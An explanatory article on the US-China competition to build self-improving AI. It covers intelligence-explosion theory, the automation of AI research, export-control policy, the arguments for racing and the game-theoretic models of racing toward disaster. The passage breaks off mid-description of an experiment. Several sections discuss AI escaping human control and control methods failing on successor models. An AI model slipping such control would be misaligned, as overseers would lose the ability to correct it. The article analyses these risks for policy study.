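# The United States, China and the race to build self-improving AI

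## What self-improving AI is and how the two countries came to compete over it

Self-improving AI is AI that does part of the work of building its successors. Companies in the United States and China use their AI models to write code, suggest experiments and run them, and they use the results to train the next generation of models. If each generation does this work better than the last, progress could accelerate, and a country a few months ahead might gain a much larger lead. Many researchers doubt this would happen, but the possibility still gives companies and governments in both countries a reason to hurry.

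### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations leave out. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

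Good's argument shows that the first machine could design a better one, but Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion also requires repetition, which Good left implicit. The first AI must build a second, the second must build a third, and so on. Good's argument doesn't establish how large each step is or how long it takes. If the steps shrink quickly, the series may produce ordinary progress or peter out.

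Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He guessed the date would be 1978.

### How the loop works

In today's version of the loop, teams of people work with many copies of a model at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own practice, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, running the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea.

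A turn of the loop might begin with a narrow task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Other tasks are more open-ended. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents (copies of the model that carry out many steps on their own) studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings with one another. When results from either kind of task hold up, engineers can use them in training the next model, which then does the same kinds of task with less help.

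*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a growing workforce. Better AI systems amount to more and faster researchers, who then produce better AI systems. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who have a stake in the matter, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The size of this workforce depends on compute, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with models. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, if running costs are like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

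Developers can use better software in further research almost at once, while better chips depend on factories and data centers that take years to build. Most of the debate is therefore about a feedback loop that involves only software.

### Assistance, self-improvement and explosion

Public argument often runs together a present fact, a possible future system and a possible consequence of that system.

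Automated AI research, which is already happening, means AI doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as coding, running experiments and choosing what to try next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report that AI takes part in most of their technical work, but this does not prove that progress is self-reinforcing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, which is that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for improvement in the next. Writing more code may not meet that test if something else limits the company's progress. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

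Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. It is full when the loop no longer needs people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean that the process of improvement acts on itself, whichever program does the work, so a single program editing its own code is only one way it could happen. Anthropic keeps the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that it was "not there yet". Ord applies it to the repeated process in which one AI builds the next. A headline about a company nearing recursive self-improvement could therefore mean either. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had the fully autonomous version in mind when he put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*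 (2026).

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Chan and colleagues have in mind years of advances happening in months or less. Full recursive self-improvement could arrive without causing an intelligence explosion, because research gets harder as people or machines use up the easy discoveries.

Economists express this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Each time the total effort ever spent on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles *r* times. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is greater than 1, the extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a constant pace, and if it is below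 1, they come more and more slowly, even without human researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold, in which this balance sets off the acceleration rather than AI reaching a particular level of intelligence.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those conditions would be hard to meet, and the estimates rest on limited historical data. If experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow, the little evidence available suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training data may also run short, some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and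 a single training run can take three months or more. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an explosion is possible at all.

### Who controls what

Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports the reasoning that links self-improving AI to national rivalry, which is that the first country or company to achieve recursive self-improvement would pull so far ahead that its competitors could not catch up. A lead can be measured in months or in capability, and if progress speeds up, a three-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability. At the extreme, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that it could impose its will on every rival.

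Three American companies are central to the race. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. They sell access to their best models but keep the trained parameters private, and they use new systems internally before releasing them. Google also designs its own AI chips. Most other developers depend on Nvidia, an American company that dominates the chip market and wants to sell its chips in China.

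In China, Alibaba (the Qwen models), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent (Hunyuan) are internet giants with data centers and huge numbers of users. DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax are younger firms that concentrate on models. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so they can't control who builds on their work, including American competitors. Even when a company publishes nothing, other developers can acquire some of its model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

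Neither government builds the leading models. Washington's main tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad. It has both loosened and tightened them. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and other fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discusses its decision to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new curbs in November 2026. Beijing decides which AI services may open to the Chinese public, steers state investment, and can restrict exports of the rare earths that electronics makers need. Even so, Adam Segal, one of the Council fellows, calls private companies the main engines of China's AI economy.

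The governments have little insight into how far AI research has been automated, because the companies hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues judge current reporting rules inadequate for collecting it.

### Chronology

- **July 2017.** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan with the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on sale.
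- **July 2025.** The Trump administration published "Winning the Race", an AI action plan that called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers and tighter enforcement of export controls.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's count turned up more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project.
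- **May 2026.** Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, on what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, and The Next Web reported that AI guardrails and H200 chips were on the agenda.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot released Kimi K3, the successor to its K2 models.
- **September 2026.** Xi visited the White House, where the two governments launched a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).
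- **November 2026.** At a third meeting, in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, by the account in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), while Trump rejected global regulation of the technology, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

### The questions in dispute

The companies hold most of the evidence on how far self-improvement has gone, and Chow notes that critics have dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Outside experts disagree too. In the Council on Foreign Relations collection, Chris McGuire thinks an "AI takeoff" may be starting, while Michael Horowitz likens AI to electricity and the combustion engine and expects no superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2026.

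Faster research could widen a lead, because a leader with better models can do research faster and so get better models sooner. But a follower can copy, distill or download much of what the leader finds, usually at lower cost. Whether the lead widens depends on which of these effects grows more quickly, and on whether compute determines how fast both sides progress.

Which country is ahead can depend on whether one compares their best models, stocks of chips, electricity supply, or use of AI in factories and armed forces. Some analysts doubt that the two countries are in a single race.

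Being first to build self-improving AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, or a few profitable months before rivals catch up. It could also lead to the first serious loss of control over an AI system.

The usual proposal for slowing both countries down is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. An agreement to do this would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is complying. Anthropic favors having the option of pacing but concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead.

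## The case that the United States must get there first

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI often make the argument in pieces, with a forecast in one place and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party in another. The whole argument runs like this:

1. AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors.
2. This process compounds, so progress accelerates.
3. A small lead therefore becomes a large one.
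4. A large lead brings military and economic dominance.
5. Chinese dominance would be much worse than American dominance.
6. So the United States must get there first.

Official American policy is that the United States must get there first. When the White House released its AI action plan in July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable", according to the National Law Review's *White House Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*.

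Statements 1 to 4 are empirical forecasts, which could prove right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the two governments. The step to a large lead also assumes that followers can't keep up by copying. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts this because Chinese labs have tended to trail American ones by only months.

The claim that Chinese dominance would be worse is a value judgment, but it includes predictions about what each government would do with the power. Beyond the premises listed, the conclusion also assumes that people can control what they build, that American effort would determine who comes first, and that no agreement could achieve the same thing more safely. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* likewise finds several unstated premises in the argument, the first being that an AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic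 advantage.

### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known full statement of this case is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected this AI to automate AI research, which would lead to vastly superhuman AI about a year later.

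In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. By his estimate, the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least as much as the coalition's. He thought such a lead would probably let its holder destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them, and that in a fast intelligence explosion even a few months might be enough.

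The Gulf War shows the advantage that better weapons give an army once it has them, but not how quickly AI-designed weapons would reach the field. Aschenbrenner's argument about speed relies on robot factories that don't yet exist.

He also took China more seriously than many people in the field did at the time. He argued that China could build power stations faster than the United States and steal whatever else it needed. If it stole a model able to do AI research, it could start an intelligence explosion of its own. He therefore wanted American labs to tighten their security at once.

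He wants democracies to win because he trusts systems that let people argue and correct mistakes, not because democracies have better values. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines. That would end the risk of coup or revolt that has limited past dictators.

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that Aschenbrenner expected a security response from Washington, which has instead struck commercial deals and loosened export controls.

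### Anthropic's two scenarios

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership", proposes policies based on this view. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends.

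In the paper, Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, fought over four things: the models' intelligence, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first and argues that a lasting lead in it comes from compute, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements to its algorithms, and this feedback loop strengthens as models do more of the research.

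Anthropic says Chinese labs have the talent but lack the chips. It says they stay close to American labs by using smuggled chips, renting restricted ones in foreign data centers, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The two scenarios differ in whether Washington stops these practices.

In the first scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match that year's releases until 2029 or 2030. Every frontier lab is American. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies find foreign customers only among a few autocracies. American defenders use better AI to push Chinese hackers out of their networks. More countries want to join the leading coalition, which expands both the market for American AI and the group that sets the rules. Washington also gains leverage over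 Beijing on AI governance and trade.

In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, partly because Chinese labs use American models in their own research. A state program called AI+ deploys these models across the economy and the armed forces so quickly that their lower quality matters little. Chinese military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers across much of the developing world on older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, help meet demand at home.

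In this second scenario, the damage comes from near-parity in model intelligence combined with fast adoption. China doesn't overtake the United States, although Anthropic warns in the paper's introduction that it might. Neither scenario includes AI building its successors without people. Self-improvement mostly explains why Anthropic thinks the decision is urgent, while the harm it describes comes through hacking, markets and military use.

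Anthropic makes three recommendations:

- **Chips.** Washington should act against smuggling, close off foreign data centers, fill gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and spend more on enforcement. Anthropic expects this to hinder distillation too, since copying a strong model also takes compute.
- **Models.** Washington should punish distillation attacks, and Congress could state clearly that they are illegal. American labs should share technical information about attacks with one another and with the government.
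- **Exports.** The administration should keep promoting American AI abroad, before cheap Chinese systems gain a foothold.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He noted that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date had since moved to 2028. He also rejected Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, arguing that electricity took decades to change armies. Ding allows that self-improving AI might spread faster, but his evidence against this is thin. He cites a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely from AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the code.

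### A lead as time for safety

A second argument is that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that time making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he thought, neither would have a reason to hold back, and anyone proposing safety laws in Washington would hear that China would jump ahead.

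Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024. He imagined American labs pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion, or moving much of their compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He argued that a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

Someone who wants dominance should keep and widen the lead, but someone who wants safety has to be willing to give up part of it, because China catches up during every month spent on caution. The safety argument also depends on fewer of the premises, since a person who doubts that AI will bring military dominance, or who distrusts Washington nearly as much as Beijing, might still want the leading developers to have time to be careful.

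They would also have to use that time, and competition among American companies makes this hard. A company a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival can't use the full year on its own. Amodei proposes domestic law, which can slow all American companies together, but he complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures. Anthropic's 2028 paper asks for a lead of 12 to 24 months but doesn't propose how much of it to give up for safety. It estimates that the present lead in model intelligence is "at least several months", so a six-month delay might use up all of it.

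Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to use up part of their lead on safety work. Once their victory was certain, Washington would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits on dangerous AI. The offer would be persuasive only if the United States still had enough of its lead.

### Withholding chips or selling them

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding China back. He preferred to rely heavily on holding China back, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's critique of American strategy, describes Washington as trying to do as much of both as possible. The two approaches conflict when an American company wants to sell chips to China.

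Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 to keep advanced chips and the tools to make them from China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he argued that these are the most important things Washington can withhold, because China already has the electricity, engineers and factories it needs. He expected Beijing to replace American chips as soon as it could, whatever Washington sold it. Sales, he said, would therefore only help Chinese companies through the shortage, without creating lasting dependence. Amodei compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies are based.

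The Trump administration has put more weight on selling American AI abroad. Its 2025 action plan calls for exporting the whole American "stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries that join an American AI alliance, according to CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan also calls for stronger controls on compute, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, still saw a marked turn from the Biden administration's reliance on restriction.

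David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took his reasoning from the software business. The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* quoted him as saying that whoever has the biggest ecosystem, with the most developers and apps, wins a technology race. Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that he opposed selling China the newest chips but supported selling the older H20 to take customers from Huawei. His colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that such sales also deprive Huawei of money for developing better chips, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

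Nvidia, which earns money from these sales, agrees. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called export controls "a failure" that gave China more reason to develop its own industry, Axios reported. In December 2025, the US government also approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to selected Chinese buyers.

At home, the same camp wants fast development and light regulation. Sacks warned in January 2026 that Americans could lose the race because of pessimism about AI, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*.

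Anthropic and the White House advisers disagree about how a lead lasts. Anthropic treats a chip in China as research equipment that feeds a self-improving loop, while the advisers treat it as a product that keeps its users on American technology. Krishnan's formula, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), is "Winning the AI race = market share". If winning means market share, self-improvement hardly matters to the argument, and a lead lasts because customers find it hard to switch. The article doubts that switching would be hard, arguing that buying American hardware won't make anyone loyal to American software.

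The case for chip export controls also depends on timing. Amodei granted in 2025 that Chinese chips would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but called this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Ding thinks AI may take a decade or more to change national power. If so, controls that spur China to build its own chip industry look much less attractive.

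### Would a Chinese lead do the harm?

In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), responding in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

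Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories, and the next release might change which was ahead. Drones require minerals, factories and trained units as well as AI. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if Chinese AI could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor repair the damage. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's would obey Beijing.

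Amodei had already given his strongest reply in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. A government that controlled them would lead in whatever it assigned them to, including weapons, hacking and propaganda. Its rivals could build drones and cyberdefenses, but these would work only if the rivals had comparably powerful AI, and they might be unable to catch up with AI that improves itself. Nuclear deterrence might also fail, because AI could find submarines, or because a government could use surveillance and propaganda to subvert another country without there being a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. Even if neither side could defeat the other, each could repress its own people indefinitely, because machines would carry out orders that soldiers and police sometimes refuse.

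This supplies the link between a better model and real harm that Bauschard found missing. It doesn't establish how large a lead would be enough or how long it would last. Amodei concedes that the attacks on nuclear deterrence may prove infeasible but argues that the stakes are too high to take the risk. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also counts against hurrying to build systems that nobody may be able to control, a tension he acknowledges. His point about repression within China is a weaker argument for being first, because an American lead wouldn't stop China from building the same tools later, and Amodei thinks that denying it chips can delay it by only a few years.

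The comparison between the two countries also depends on how the United States would behave. Amodei lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, and says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He wants new limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance or propaganda, and his case for American leadership depends on those limits. The forum essay *China won't win the AI race* raises the possibility that China's ruling party, preoccupied with keeping power, might be quicker than Washington to stop an AI that threatened to escape control.

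## The case that racing makes both countries less safe

Amodei acknowledges that hurrying may produce systems nobody can control, and opponents of the race center their case on that danger. They argue that whoever takes time for safety falls behind whoever doesn't, so everyone takes less care than they would like. A disaster with superhuman AI also wouldn't stay inside the country that caused it.

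### How competition rewards haste

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give this as an example of competitive pressure and add that even developers who would rather be cautious may feel forced to rush. A company that delays a model for a month of extra tests bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits if a disaster is avoided.

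Domestic law of the kind Amodei proposes could solve this problem within one country. But governments are competing too, and a government that fears losing has a reason not to regulate its companies, which weakens the main check on competition between them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* of a race to the bottom in both safety practices and their regulation.

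### A model of cutting corners

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

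A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, the teams are close in skill and the one that takes the most risks tends to win.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one team then reduces its level by a small amount *ε*.

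- **Gain.** Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*. The gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- **Cost.** It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins now carry *ε* more risk. The cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep reducing *s* until the two balance, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

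With *µ* = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two completely hostile teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the United States and China, so only the direction of these effects matters.

Surprisingly, letting two hostile teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when *µ* = 1. When every team can see every capability, the leader's level of safety is limited to its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. If the leader took more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. Because a larger lead allows more safety, the result also lends some support to the American argument that a lead gives time for safety.

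Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks. If skill also matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

### A worked example

A simpler game with two countries shows how much depends on what each side thinks of losing. The numbers are illustrative. Each country chooses to be careful or hasty:

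- If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 10%.
- If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 30%.
- If both are hasty, each wins half the time and the risk is 40%.

A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and *v* if its rival wins safely, where *v* is the same as 1 − *e* in the older model. Its expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the sum of its chance of winning and *v* times its chance of losing. For example, when both countries are careful and *v* = 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675.

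| A country's choice and its rival's | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.810 |
| Hasty, rival careful | 0.560 | 0.630 | 0.672 |
| Careful, rival hasty | 0.140 | 0.420 | 0.588 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.540 |

When losing is as bad as a disaster (*v* = 0), each country does better by hurrying, whether its rival takes care (0.560 against 0.450) or also hurries (0.300 against 0.140). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries hurry and get 0.300 each, although both would have got 0.450 by taking care.

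At *v* = 0.5, each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or hasty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual care is stable if each side trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, a country does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 40%.

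At *v* = 0.8, a country does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, because losing the race is acceptable enough that avoiding it isn't worth risking disaster.

The risks of disaster are the same in all three columns, so which game the countries are playing depends on how bad losing looks to them. The game changes at about *v* = 0.35 and again at about *v* = 0.62. The two countries could also see losing differently. If *v* were 0 for Washington and 0.8 for Beijing, the United States would hurry, China would take care, and both would face a 30% risk of disaster.

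This lesson assumes that being careful means building more slowly, so that somebody still wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, instead models a complete pause, in which nobody builds superintelligence. If its rival has paused, a country can't lose the race, so it weighs only the prize for building alone against the risk of disaster. If disaster is likely or bad enough, the country does better to pause too, which makes the game a stag hunt. A 10% risk is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

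In the RAND model, a country that hurries while its rival doesn't becomes more likely to come first. If that increase in probability, multiplied by the advantage of coming first over coming second, exceeds the shared harm from a risky AI, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, mutual care can be stable. Mutual haste is always stable too, because haste by one country is enough to impose the full shared harm on both, and care by the other doesn't reduce it. In the worked example, by contrast, one country's care still cuts the risk from 40% to 30%, so care can be the better choice even against a hasty rival.

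Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Countries that believe self-improvement is about to take off will therefore find it harder to cooperate, because cheating now may decide the contest before the other side can respond.

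### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the two assumptions that the case for racing depends on, but argue that they count against racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

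If both hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited attack on data centers or chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realize what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
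- The United States might hide its progress. Projects of this size use too much electricity and too many chips and people for that to be likely.
- China might expect to win, and so have no reason to attack. But that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The last of these removes the margin that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want from a lead. Also, if China can steal the research, the American project speeds up China's, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

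The assumptions behind the race also imply a greater danger of losing control of the AI. An AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. To get decisively ahead of all other AI systems, it would probably have to improve very fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Methods for controlling one generation might then not work on the next. Even an AI that stayed under control would give whoever ran it power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup in the United States far easier, and that a fast, secret project would leave little room for democratic oversight.

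They conclude that the countries face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But they chose the numbers to express their view of the dangers, so the low threshold isn't independent support for that view.

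They also give an example in which a country would choose to race. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower the 20% chance that China builds one.

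Aschenbrenner shares the premise about military advantage but calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He reasons that each side would be too tempted to break out of the treaty if being months behind could mean being behind forever. Katzke and Futerman disagree with him about what a country gets by racing alone. They think it gets war, an uncontrollable machine or a tyranny at home, while Aschenbrenner thinks a careful leader with a big enough lead could avoid all three.

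AI can raise the risk of war even if the military advantage it seems to offer isn't real. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the military balance and expect to win. A government that fears a rival is about to destroy its nuclear deterrent could be quick to attack in a crisis, even if it is mistaken. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, both countries have less to fear from losing the race and so less reason to race.

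Graylin objects to the prisoner's dilemma for different reasons. The two prisoners choose once, in separate rooms, whereas Washington and Beijing can watch each other, talk and respond over many years. He therefore recommends starting with cooperation and then answering in kind. He compares the contest to a stag hunt in which the United States hunts alone for the stag, which is superintelligence, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories, hospitals and schools. He proposes that both countries focus first on using ordinary AI, then pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage the risks.

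The stag hunt comparison assumes that the United States can't succeed alone, which supporters of the race deny. Repeated rounds also encourage cooperation less than Graylin suggests if one side can end the game. His advice is stronger for commercial AI, where competition will certainly continue, than for a system that might let one country win outright. He partly recognizes this, since he thinks national security still resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

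### How people play race games

No direct evidence exists of how governments would behave, so researchers have used wargames. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 wargame by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the sides that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so this mostly shows that people who think through the situation find an attack plausible.

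In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After at least five rounds, the race ended at a random point and the player in front won a prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen it, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

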